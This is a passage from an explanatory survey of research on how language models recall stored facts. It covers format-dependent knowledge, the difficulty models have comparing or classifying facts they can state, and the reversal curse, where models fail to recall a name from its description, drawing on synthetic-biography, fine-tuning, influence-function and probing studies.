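Some evidence from a larger model suggests that different ways of asking for a fact rely on partly different mechanisms. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 real facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice, and judging whether a statement is true. If all formats drew on one store, a fact the model could already produce in one format should appear in every other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could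 test, the fact did not appear by the expected checkpoint.

Elhelo and colleagues also searched several other models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that the model needs to recall a fact in one format but not in others. In a representative set of results, on countries and their official languages, removing such a set cut accuracy in the targeted format by 29–89% and changed accuracy on other formats and other facts by at most 8%. The search was designed to find format-specific parts, so the results don't rule out shared ones. But if the formats rely on even partly separate parts, it is less surprising that training on plain questions barely changes performance on parity.

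### Comparisons by GPT-4 and later models

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tried similar questions on GPT-4, using 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4 could state their birth dates about 99% of the time. When it had to answer only yes or no to whether one person was born before another, it was right for 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950. For pairs born between 1900 and 1910, its accuracy was 52.3%, slightly worse than the 54.5% expected from guessing. It could answer such questions correctly if it wrote out the dates first.

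Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the drop reflects how many relevant examples GPT-4 saw in training. But a narrower range of years also makes the question harder because knowing roughly when somebody lived is no longer enough to answer it.

A newer and broader test supports this second reading. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten attributes, from building heights to city populations, and the researchers separately asked each model for the numbers. Ranking the two items by the model's own numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than asking the model to compare them. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but made worse comparisons than those models did.

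Lehmann and colleagues found that the order of the two items had a large effect on the models' answers. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. Models also tended to choose the more famous item. For the smallest models, a simple statistical predictor that used order, fame and word associations, but no numbers, predicted the model's choice better than the model's own numerical estimates did. The larger models' choices matched their estimates more often, especially when the two estimates were far apart or accurate.

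Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing raised their accuracy by 5–9 percentage points, much less than hints did in the synthetic experiments. The Qwen3 models had no fine-tuning on comparison questions, so their results reflect both the difficulty of using a stored number and the difficulty of doing a task they hadn't practised. Lack of practice affects the bioS results less, because that model was trained on thousands of examples of the same question used in the test.

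### Renaming a fact and grouping it

Allen-Zhu and Li included two tasks that look like classification but are much easier. One asks for the number of a person's birth month, from 1 to 12, and the other for the full luckiness score of a person's major, from 0 to 99. In both, every value gets its own label.

After training on 50,000 people, the model gave the correct score of a held-out person's major 91.7% of the time in a direct answer. It gave the correct remainder after dividing that score by 20 only 33.4% of the time, and after dividing it by 5, 31.6%. Months show the same pattern at smaller training sizes. With 10,000 people, the model gave the month's number correctly 91.6% of the time, but correctly said whether it was even only 75.9% of the time. The remainders and whether a month is even can be worked out from the numbers, so the model would have done much better on these questions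 by giving the number first.

Allen-Zhu and Li call the successful cases transfer learning, or rephrasing. The model can already get from Anya's name to "Communications", so fine-tuning only has to replace that word with "28". In a similar experiment, Mehri and Schütze taught models to answer "crab" for places in Europe. When 20 unrelated majors share the label "3", the old and new answers no longer match one to one.

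The labels also differ in how much information they give the model during training. A score out of 100 practically identifies the stored fact that the question is about, whereas a yes or no fits half of all people. The model can also get the yes or no right in training by memorizing the answer for each name, which doesn't help it answer for anyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li ran no experiment that separates these two explanations, and both may be right.

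The model gives 91.7% of the scores correctly after relabelling, so it must have enough information about the major when it chooses its answer, which also means that a lack of this information can't explain the failures. If the final hidden state has a separate direction for each major, the output layer could in principle add up the 20 directions that belong to the label "3", just as a linear probe could. The grouping therefore doesn't obviously require any further computation, but fine-tuning doesn't learn it. The restricted form of fine-tuning doesn't explain this, since Allen-Zhu and Li report that updating all the weights worked even less well.

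### Does the fact arrive too late?

One proposed explanation is that the model retrieves the fact too late to classify it. Suppose that a model with 12 layers retrieves "October" at the answer position only in layer 11. It can still output "October", but it has only one layer left to work out that October is an even-numbered month.

Adding more tokens doesn't solve the problem by itself. Attention in layer 8 reads what layer 7 computed at earlier tokens, so no later token can read what layer 12, the last layer, computed at an earlier one. That result can return to the first layer only if the model writes it as a word. Once the model writes "October", all 12 layers can work on it. Allen-Zhu and Li had the model produce filler ("dot dot dot dot") before its answer, which made no noticeable difference. The timing explanation predicts this, because filler adds positions without adding layers.

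The best-known support for this idea comes from work on questions that chain two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found that models work out the first step in lower layers and the second in upper ones. They suggested that a model fails when it finishes the first step after the layers that hold the second fact. To test this, they fed a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which often recovered the right answer.

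*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests another possible explanation for that result. The early layers may recall the relevant facts too weakly, and inserting a state from a deeper layer may strengthen that recall. In that case, the intervention would help even if no information had arrived late.

The most direct measurements of timing use the same kind of biographies as Allen-Zhu and Li. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained small models with 11 layers and measured how much of each fact a simple readout could recover after every layer. They counted this in bits:

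readable information = log₂(number of possible values) − prediction loss

For a birth city with 200 possible values, the maximum is 7.64 bits. Models that had stored more facts retrieved them later in the network. The readout reached half of its final score 65% of the way through the network in models that had memorized 20,000 people, 83% of the way through with 50,000 people, and 92% of the way through with 100,000 people, which falls between the last two layers.

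Making the network deeper didn't leave much more room after retrieving a fact. In models with 44 or 88 layers of the same width, the readout reached the halfway point only after 81–88% of the layers. This makes sense if ordinary training rewards the model only for producing a fact at the end, so nothing pushes it to retrieve the fact sooner.

These measurements support the premise that models can retrieve facts late, but they don't show that late retrieval causes the failures on parity and ranking, because Massoli and colleagues did not test these models on classification or comparison. The models' layers are also a quarter as wide as those in Allen-Zhu and Li's main model, so facts about 100,000 people take up much more of their capacity, and that larger model may well retrieve its facts earlier.

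The parity results also count against the strongest version of the explanation, that the model has no layers left to work with once it has retrieved the month. If that were true, more training examples of the same kind shouldn't help, but they raised accuracy on parity from 60.4% to 95.3%. The model must have learned to use the month without writing it, whether by retrieving it sooner or by grouping the months at the output. Late retrieval may still make this hard to learn.

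### A comparison circuit that appears after very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed that an ordinary transformer can learn to compare stored facts properly. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on facts about 1,000 entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute had 20 possible values. The model saw 10% of the facts only as plain statements. For the other facts, the training data also included comparisons, about seven per fact. They then tested the model on comparisons between the facts in the 10%.

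At first, the model memorized its training examples and did badly on new ones. Long after its training accuracy had levelled off, it began to get new comparisons right, including those between facts that had not appeared in any training comparison. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

Wang and colleagues then looked at how the trained model makes the comparison. By layer 5, it has retrieved both values, each at the position of its own entity, which leaves several layers for comparing them. Layers 5 to 8 compare the values and choose the word for "younger", "older" or "the same age". Swapping in hidden states from other examples confirmed that the final answer depends on these intermediate states.

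When facts had to be chained, the same kind of model learned to combine only those that had appeared in other chains during training, and this took around 50 times as many steps as memorizing the training data. Even after two million steps, it could not combine facts it had seen only on their own. In a comparison, the model can look up both facts at the same time in the lower layers, but in a chain it has to look up the second fact in the upper layers. Training does not encourage the model to store a copy of a fact there if that fact has never been the second step of a chain.

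This account also fits the model's slow success on parity. Getting from Anya to "even" takes two steps, from Anya to October and from October to even. Every training question uses the second step, so training should push the upper layers to store which months are even. For held-out people, only the first step is new, and the lower layers can already do it. The model should therefore succeed eventually, as it did. Wang and colleagues didn't test this case, so this explanation is an inference from their results.

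Any of several differences from Wang and colleagues' experiment might explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's model did so badly at comparing majors. Wang and colleagues mixed facts and comparisons from the start of training, so their model could learn to store facts in a way that suited both. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their model on comparisons for 50,000 steps, after it had already stored the facts. Their majors also had 100 possible values, compared with 20 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Finally, their test was stricter because they held out whole people. Wang and colleagues held out individual facts, so an entity whose age never appeared in a training comparison could still appear in comparisons of other attributes.

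### Running the same layers more than once

If the problem is that the model retrieves facts too late or lacks copies of them in its upper layers, a natural remedy is to send the hidden states through the same layers again. A looped transformer does this. Its lower layers can use a fact retrieved in the previous pass, and it can again look up facts stored in those layers.

Wang and colleagues tried a simple form of this by making the last four layers of their model identical to the first four. The model then learned, though slowly, to chain facts it had seen only on their own. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, confirmed the effect with a block of four layers. The block failed completely on such chains when used once, but succeeded after long training when used two or more times. An ordinary eight-layer model, with as much computation as two passes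 through the block, could find the intermediate entity but never completed the second step.

Looping appears to help models combine what they have learned, but not store more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. In smaller experiments with synthetic biographies, models stored about two bits per parameter with or without looping. In one test of combining what they had learned, models had to solve arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, two layers used six times got 78.0% right, compared with 7.5% for two layers used once and 34.8% for twelve separate layers, which used the same amount of computation as the looped model.

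Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn questions that chain three facts. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that each pass can retrieve further facts or apply a procedure to those already retrieved. The arithmetic test is weaker evidence for this than the chained questions, because its numbers are in the prompt and the model only has to store the rules.

Massoli and colleagues provide causal evidence that a looped model uses the intermediate facts it retrieves. They took one of Kohli and colleagues' models, which runs its block six times, and gave it chains of ten facts. Partway through, they replaced the part of a hidden state that represented the current entity with the corresponding part from a different chain. The final answer switched to the one implied by the new entity in 79–99% of cases. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by another route,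 the answer almost always stayed the same.

They also found that looped models don't have to retrieve facts late. When they trained the models to predict the answer after every pass, and gave each pass its own readout, nearly all of the information was readable after the first pass in all eight configurations they tested. Their other models therefore retrieved facts late because of how they were trained. A direct test of the timing explanation would be to train one model to retrieve facts early and another to retrieve them late, then teach both parity and rankings. None of these studies of looped models did this.

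Looping also has limits. Kohli and colleagues report that too many passes make the predictions worse, which they call overthinking. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) raises a further doubt about models that share layers in this way, reporting that a model that has learned to combine facts through very long training may not transfer that ability to new facts as well as expected. A model in use has to keep taking in new facts, and looping will be of limited practical help if each one needs the same long training before the model can reason with it.

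## Finding a name from its description

Language models do much worse on inverse search than on parity questions, even though inverse search requires only finding the name that goes with a fact, while parity and ranking questions require computing something new from it. Training on such questions slowly improves their answers about parity but has made almost no difference to inverse search.

### What counts as a reverse query

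Suppose the training text says "A is the father of B" and always names A first. A forward query gives A and asks for B, while a reverse query gives B and asks for A. The direction depends on which name the query gives, not on how it words the relation. "Who is the father of B?" is therefore a reverse query, even though it repeats the wording of the training text. "Who is the son of A?" is a forward query, even though the model has to know that "son" is the inverse of "father" to answer it.

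Berglund and colleagues define the reversal curse in terms of probabilities. Take a model that has trained on "n is d", where n is a name and d is a description. It shows the curse if

P(n | d) is no higher than P(n′ | d)

where n′ is some other name, chosen at random. This asks for more than a wrong answer. A model that ranked the right name tenth out of a hundred would answer wrongly, but it would have learned something about the reverse direction.

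Not every statement implies its reverse. If a description d fits exactly one person, named n, then "n is d" implies "d is n". But "dogs are mammals" implies only that mammals include dogs, so a fair reverse query has to reword the relation too.

A reverse query can also have several correct answers. In the bioS data, 100,000 people share 67,200 possible birth dates. A model that found everyone born on a given date and picked one of them at random would name the intended person about half the time, on average. Shared birth dates lower the best possible score, but they can't explain a score near zero. Adding the birth city to the query leaves a single answer in almost every case.

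A model can sometimes answer a reversed question by using other facts from its training data. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, call a reversal strict if the training data contain no other facts from which the model could work out the answer. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on short articles about a hierarchy of categories with nonsense names, and it did somewhat better than chance at reversals. They suggest that related facts helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might get from eagles back to birds because it has also read that eagles have wings. If it has read only an isolated fact about one invented person, it has no related facts to use in this way.

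### Celebrities who don't exist

In their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about celebrities that GPT-4 had made up. The facts were split into three groups of 30. In one group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements work both ways. Each fact had 30 wordings per order, and the test questions used new wordings.

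These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

| What came first in the training text | Correct answers, same order | Correct answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name. This doesn't explain the 0.0% beside it, where the answer is a name. The form of the question doesn't explain it either, because the model could answer nearly all questions like "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?" when the description came before the name in training.

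A model can partly learn a link and still answer incorrectly, so the researchers also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name. They tested 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. In 11 of the models, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. With only 30 names per model, the test could miss a very small effect, but it gave no evidence that the models had learned even a weak link from description to name.

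Berglund and colleagues found similar results with instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-1 models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". The instructions told the models which answer to give to each question, stating the question first in one dataset and the answer first in the other. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, as a demonstration.

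The researchers then asked the other 100 questions. Models whose instructions had put the question first answered correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 7% for models whose instructions had put the answer first. The researchers attribute even these few correct answers to chance, since a model can sometimes be right by reusing an answer that suits the topic.

### Models that have read only biographies

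Fine-tuning lets researchers control everything a model reads about an invented celebrity, but not what it read before. Fine-tuning is also a short, late stage of training, and a model might store facts differently when it learns them during pretraining. A few days after Berglund and colleagues published their results, Allen-Zhu and Li published experiments that avoided both problems, because their models had read only synthetic biographies and questions about them.

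The test used ten kinds of inverse question. Some gave only a birth date and asked for the full name. The easiest gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name. For example, one asks for the first name of the person who studied Communications at MIT, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The answer is Anya. As before, the models were trained on questions about half of the people. Whenever the biographies named the person first, accuracy on the other half was near zero, even on the easiest questions.

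Mixed training, which worked well for forward questions, did not help here either. Each practice question puts the attributes before the name, so the model is trained on the reverse order for the people in those questions, but it doesn't learn to reverse the facts about anyone else.

The attributes helped the model trained on unvaried biographies retrieve the employer, which came later in the text, but not the name, which came earlier.

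### When the name comes later

Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the first mention of the name. One version begins "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and names Anya in the second sentence. Other versions don't give the name until the third sentence or the end. The researchers include these results only for comparison, because finding the name from the date then follows the order of the training text and is no longer inverse search.

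Only the first mention of a name seems to matter. In one dataset where inverse search failed, every sentence began with the full name and the sentences came in random order, so Anya's name would often have come straight after her birth date. But the name had already appeared by then, and the model could predict it by copying it from an earlier sentence. Linking the name to the date would have done little to improve the prediction.

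This explanation is an inference from the results, but it fits later work. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on four reversal tests and concluded that reversal works only if training explicitly makes the model predict the entity that answers the reverse query. Adding reversed text to the training data is an obvious remedy for the same reason.

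### Wording, size and practice

Varied wording greatly improved the models' ability to answer forward questions, but it did not remove the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-3 model on a larger dataset that had 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each, or 40,000 documents in all. For facts with the description first, the model answered 99.9% of questions in the trained order and none in the reverse order. Inverse search also failed in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where each biography drew on billions of possible combinations of wording and sentence order.

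Larger models did no better. The GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters assigned the right name no higher a probability, relative to a random name, than the one with 350 million did. Allen-Zhu and Li got almost identical results with larger GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models and more data.

A shortage of examples is also unlikely to explain the failure. Thirty celebrities described in both orders, or 1,000 demonstrations of instructions, might be too few to teach a model that facts are reversible, but the bioS models practised inverse questions about 50,000 people, all in the same few forms as the test questions.

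### Reversing a fact in the prompt

Faulty logic is an unlikely explanation too, because models can reverse a fact given in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples and then a statement about an invented celebrity, and asked for that statement in the other order. Every size of the model scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one.

This is an easy test, because the model can copy the only relevant name or description from its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues made it harder by putting the facts about all the invented celebrities in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt. For each description, they compared the probability Gemini assigned to the right name with the probabilities it assigned to three wrong ones. The right name almost always had the highest probability when the facts were in the prompt, but almost never did when Gemini had instead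 been fine-tuned on them.

The second result is below chance, which is about 25% with four names to choose from. This is because the fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. The correct names belonged to celebrities whose names had always come before their descriptions, so the model had never been trained to produce them in answer to anything.

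The reversal curse might therefore be only a bias against names the model has not practised producing, with the link from description to name still stored. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added training examples that asked for a random name from the dataset, with no description, so that the model practised producing every name. After ordinary fine-tuning, it still failed to find names from their descriptions, even with up to 16 attempts at each question. Again, putting the data in the prompt worked better than any other method they tried.

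The comparison shows that these models can reverse a fact when they can read it in the prompt. It doesn't show that they can use the relation's meaning when they have to recall the fact from their weights. Showing that requires separating the relation's meaning from the order of the names.

### Changing the meaning without changing the order

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented people, in groups of three, linked by family relations and friendships. For most groups, the text stated each relation from both sides, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", so that the models could learn what the relation words mean. For 500 other groups, the text stated each relation from only one side, and the training included no practice questions about these people.

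The researchers then asked about the 500 groups. Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires an inference, because the training text states only that A is the father of B. But A is in the question and B is the answer, so they appear in the same order as in the training text. When the models had trained on 2,000 fully described groups, their accuracy on such questions rose above 95%.

"Who is the father of B?" requires no inference, since the text says who B's father is. But it is a reverse query, and accuracy on such queries peaked at about 50%. The models did far better on questions that used a new word but kept the order of the text.

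Reversing a statement about friendship doesn't require a new word, because if A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A. If the difficulty lay in matching words such as "father" and "son", reverse queries about friends should be easier. Zhu and colleagues found that when the questions had the same order, models did about equally well on symmetric relations, such as friendship, and on pairs such as father and son. Accuracy was far lower on reverse queries for both.

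A score of about 50% is still much better than the bioS models' scores. One likely reason is that the sentences about each group came in random order and included each person's job. If "B works as a chef" comes just before "A is the father of B", the model has to predict A's name after reading B's. B's name therefore sometimes came before A's in the training text, even though every statement of the relation named A first.

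Zhu and colleagues also report that the gap between forward and reverse questions disappears for jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. But both forms of their question, "What is the job of A?" and "A's job is what?", name the person and ask for the job. Neither is a reverse query in the sense used here, so the result doesn't show that the models could find a person from a job.

Their comparison with a diffusion language model is more informative. Such a model learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. On questions about people, it did about as well in reverse as forward, averaging about four percentage points higher in reverse. The researchers had to rearrange the training text for this model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the order of prediction causes the difficulty with reverse questions.

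All of these reversal tests used small models and text built from a few templates. Zhu and colleagues also continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on their data, but they tested it only on facts given in the prompt.

### Which sentences teach a large model a fact

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, provides evidence about much larger pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its training data included one more piece of text. Roughly speaking, a text gets a high score for a given answer if the change in the weights that would help the model predict the text would also make that answer more likely. The calculation also accounts for how sensitive the model is to changes in different weights.

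The researchers first looked for real training passages that influenced models to complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". The most influential passages consistently mentioned the presidency before Washington's name. For the larger models, they kept this order even though their wording varied a lot.

They then tested this directly with sentences about a made-up country. The model had to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that gave the office and then the name had a high influence across many wordings that kept the meaning. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, so the method measured more than shared words.

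Putting Pfaff's name first also reduced the influence sharply, though not to zero. To explain the remaining influence, the researchers deleted the words about the presidency from the reversed sentence, and the influence stayed the same. The reversed sentence had therefore helped only by making the string "Zorald Pfaff" more familiar, not by linking it to the office. The researchers got the same result with a made-up substance, Gleem, and its ingredients.

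The effect of order extends beyond isolated facts about people to translation, a general skill. When a model translated a passage from English into Mandarin, the 100 most influential training passages mostly had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Swapping the order of the two languages in these passages generally cut their influence by a factor of ten or more. In one example from the largest model, influence fell from 0.116 to 0.030, not much above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

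Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to estimate the effect of the added sentences, without retraining the models. Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around the final weights, and the researchers calculated them only for the MLP layers. They warn that a model could still learn to generalize across word orders through larger changes during training, which the method might miss. The reversal curse also appeared in the fine-tuning and from-scratch experiments, which do involve such training. The influence scores support those results with evidence from large models trained on ordinary text, which the synthetic experiments lack.

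### Real people and real books

The test that made the reversal curse famous has much weaker controls. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs, and then asked it for a child of each parent.

GPT-4's score of 33% on the second question covers only pairs that it had already got right in the other direction. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100%, so the gap is wider than 79% against 33% suggests. The scoring was also generous. The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once, because GPT-4 might correctly name a brother or sister of the celebrity instead. Their paper also gives a score of 28% for the same test, which appears to be the average over single attempts.

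GPT-4's developers may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, which could make it avoid some questions about celebrities' parents. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Llama-1 models that had no such training. These were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data names these families in each order. Text about a film star is more likely to name the star before the mother, which would produce the gap in accuracy if the reversal curse is real. Some of the 33% of reverse questions that GPT-4 answered correctly could then come from text that names the parent first. The two questions also differ in how familiar the name is, since the forward question gives a famous name and the reverse question usually gives an obscure one. The celebrity test shows that the problem occurs in real use,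 but the controlled experiments are much better evidence for its cause.

The order of the training text is more certain for novels, because every copy has the same sentences in the same order. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for the sentence after or before each one. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. They treat this only as an illustration because they couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data.

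Many people who know a text by heart would also struggle to recite it backwards, so Allen-Zhu and Li used a fairer comparison. They took 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the first character given the other three. Both models had great difficulty, while the researchers estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle school education would get more than 80% right. Berglund and colleagues note that people also recall sequences less well backwards than forwards, but they know of no human result as stark as the models' complete failure in their experiment with invented celebrities.

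## Facts that large models recognise but do not recall

A model that cannot name someone from a description may still have stored the link between the description and the name. People often fail to recall a name but recognise it in a list. If language models do the same, the reversal curse would be a problem of access rather than storage, and the right kind of question should let the model retrieve the name.

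### Choosing a name from four

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, tested this idea with the celebrities that Berglund and colleagues used. They kept the set of facts that always put the name first and the set that always put the description first. They fine-tuned six open chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on both sets together. Then they tested every fact with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The wrong options came from the same set as the right one, so a model couldn't rule them out by whether the name or the description had come first in training.

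The table gives the range across the six models:

| Order in training text | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%. The scores for open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response, so a response can score a few percent just by sharing some words with the right answer.

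When the training text put the name first, the models almost never produced the name from the description, but they picked it from a list about 65–78% of the time. When the text put the description first, the models usually answered Uriah Hawthorne when asked openly who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but they did little or no better than guessing when that name was one of four options. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern, scoring above 95% on the open questions and about 27% on the multiple-choice questions.

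Recognition is therefore not just an easier version of recall. Whether it succeeds depends on how the training text was ordered.

### Starting from the name

Lin and colleagues propose that models have a "thinking bias", a tendency to use names as the starting point for recalling facts. They asked four of the fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. Even when the question gave a description and the names appeared only among the options, 70% to 97% of the written facts began with a name. The original chat models did the same in at least 91% of cases when tested on 149 real celebrities.

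Text that always puts the description before the name doesn't teach a model the link from the name to the description, which it needs when it starts from "Uriah Hawthorne". In one example, a model had learned that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but on a multiple-choice question it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, was the composer, and chose Pendleton.

The researchers also measured how much names and descriptions contributed to the answer in two Llama models, using a score that combines each attention weight with its effect on the model's error. Names contributed more than descriptions in the middle and later layers.

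The bias was hard to remove. Description-first scores stayed near chance even when the model was trained for 20 passes instead of 3. Training on multiple-choice questions about some of the description-first celebrities improved scores for those celebrities but not for the others. Name length didn't explain the bias, which remained when the researchers used names that were slightly longer, on average, than the descriptions. A similar experiment with invented novels, using titles in place of names, gave the same pattern.

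Lin and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from ordinary text. In a sample of English Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, the name was the grammatical subject in 76.9%. This cause is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on text with a different balance.

Late retrieval, which may also make classification harder, could contribute. If a model retrieves the name only in its top layers, it has no layers left for matching the name to an option. Writing the name down first should then help. It helped three of the four models, which chose the right name for 42–48% of description-first facts after writing a fact, up from 27–29%. The fourth hardly changed. But the same instruction made all four models worse at choosing names for name-first facts, so these results don't establish whether late retrieval contributes.

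### What choosing from a list requires

Lin and colleagues conclude that models understand that the name and the description belong together, and that the reversal curse is probably a failure of backward recall. But a model can answer the multiple-choice questions without a stored link from description to name, because the name is among the options. It can read "Daphne Barrington", recall in the trained direction that she directed "A Journey Through Time", and match this with the question.

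In terms of probabilities, the model only has to find the name n in the list for which P(d | n) is highest, where d is the description. Name-first text teaches exactly this probability. An open question calls for P(n | d) instead. Bayes' theorem relates the two:

P(n | d) = P(d | n) × P(n) / P(d)

The forward facts determine the answer in principle, but to use them in an open question, the model would have to try every name it might know. If the question lists four names, the model would only have to try those.

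The description-first facts are good evidence for this reading, because the models recognised only the facts that they could recall from the name. If training had stored a link that worked in both directions, or if the models were only choosing the name that had appeared most often alongside the description, the order of the text should not have mattered, and they should have recognised names from either set.

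Berglund and colleagues used a better test for a reverse link. They gave the model only the description and found that the right name was no more probable than a random one. Lin and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the reverse link being absent, even though the models can often recognize the right name.

### Right answers that a model never gives

There is better evidence that a model can contain information that its answers almost never show, but it comes from a study that wasn't about reversal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured knowledge by how well a model's signals separate right answers from wrong ones. For each question, they computed

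K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

A K of 1 means every right answer scores above every wrong one. The score can come from anything the model computes, so the definition covers both knowledge the model expresses and knowledge it contains but does not express.

The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, had another language model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. They then scored the answers with two external methods and one internal method. The external methods used the probability that the model would generate the answer, or the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method applied a linear probe, trained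 on other questions, to the model's hidden state after it read the question and a candidate answer.

The probe gave a higher average K than any external method for all three models and all four relations. Its average relative advantage over the best external method was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than using the probability of generating it. So even without a probe, the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

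For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. This share fell to 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the designation "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

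Models lose accuracy when the right answer is missing from their samples. On average, their single best guesses were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

Some of the 9% may be luck. The right answer to the Volvo question had to outrank only four wrong ones, which would happen a fifth of the time with random scoring. Questions about spouses or authors probably drew many more wrong answers, which would make lucky rankings rarer. The probe is also unlikely to have merely learned to favor likely answers. Its training examples of right answers were the models' own best guesses, so a probe that had learned this shortcut would have ranked the never-generated answers low.

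But the probe, too, uses a hidden state that the model computes with the candidate answer in its input, so "Volvo Buses" could itself be the cue that brings up the B58. The researchers also didn't control which of the two names came first in the training text. A model that had mostly read sentences naming an author before a book might confirm the author of that book but be unable to name them from the title. Some of this hidden knowledge could therefore be an instance of the reversal curse.

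### WikiProfile's test of encoded and known facts

Outsiders can't train probes on commercial models whose hidden states they can't see. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies entirely on models' answers. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each.

One fact is that the Scottish band Love and Money was formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions give the model the article's text up to Paterson's name. The model has to continue the text in one and answer a question about the bassist in the other. Two direct questions ask for the bassist without the article, one in wording close to the article's and the other in a more conversational style. Two reverse questions ask for the band in the same two styles. A question is direct if its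 answer is the entity that comes later in the article. The last four questions repeat the direct and reverse ones as multiple choice, with four options each.

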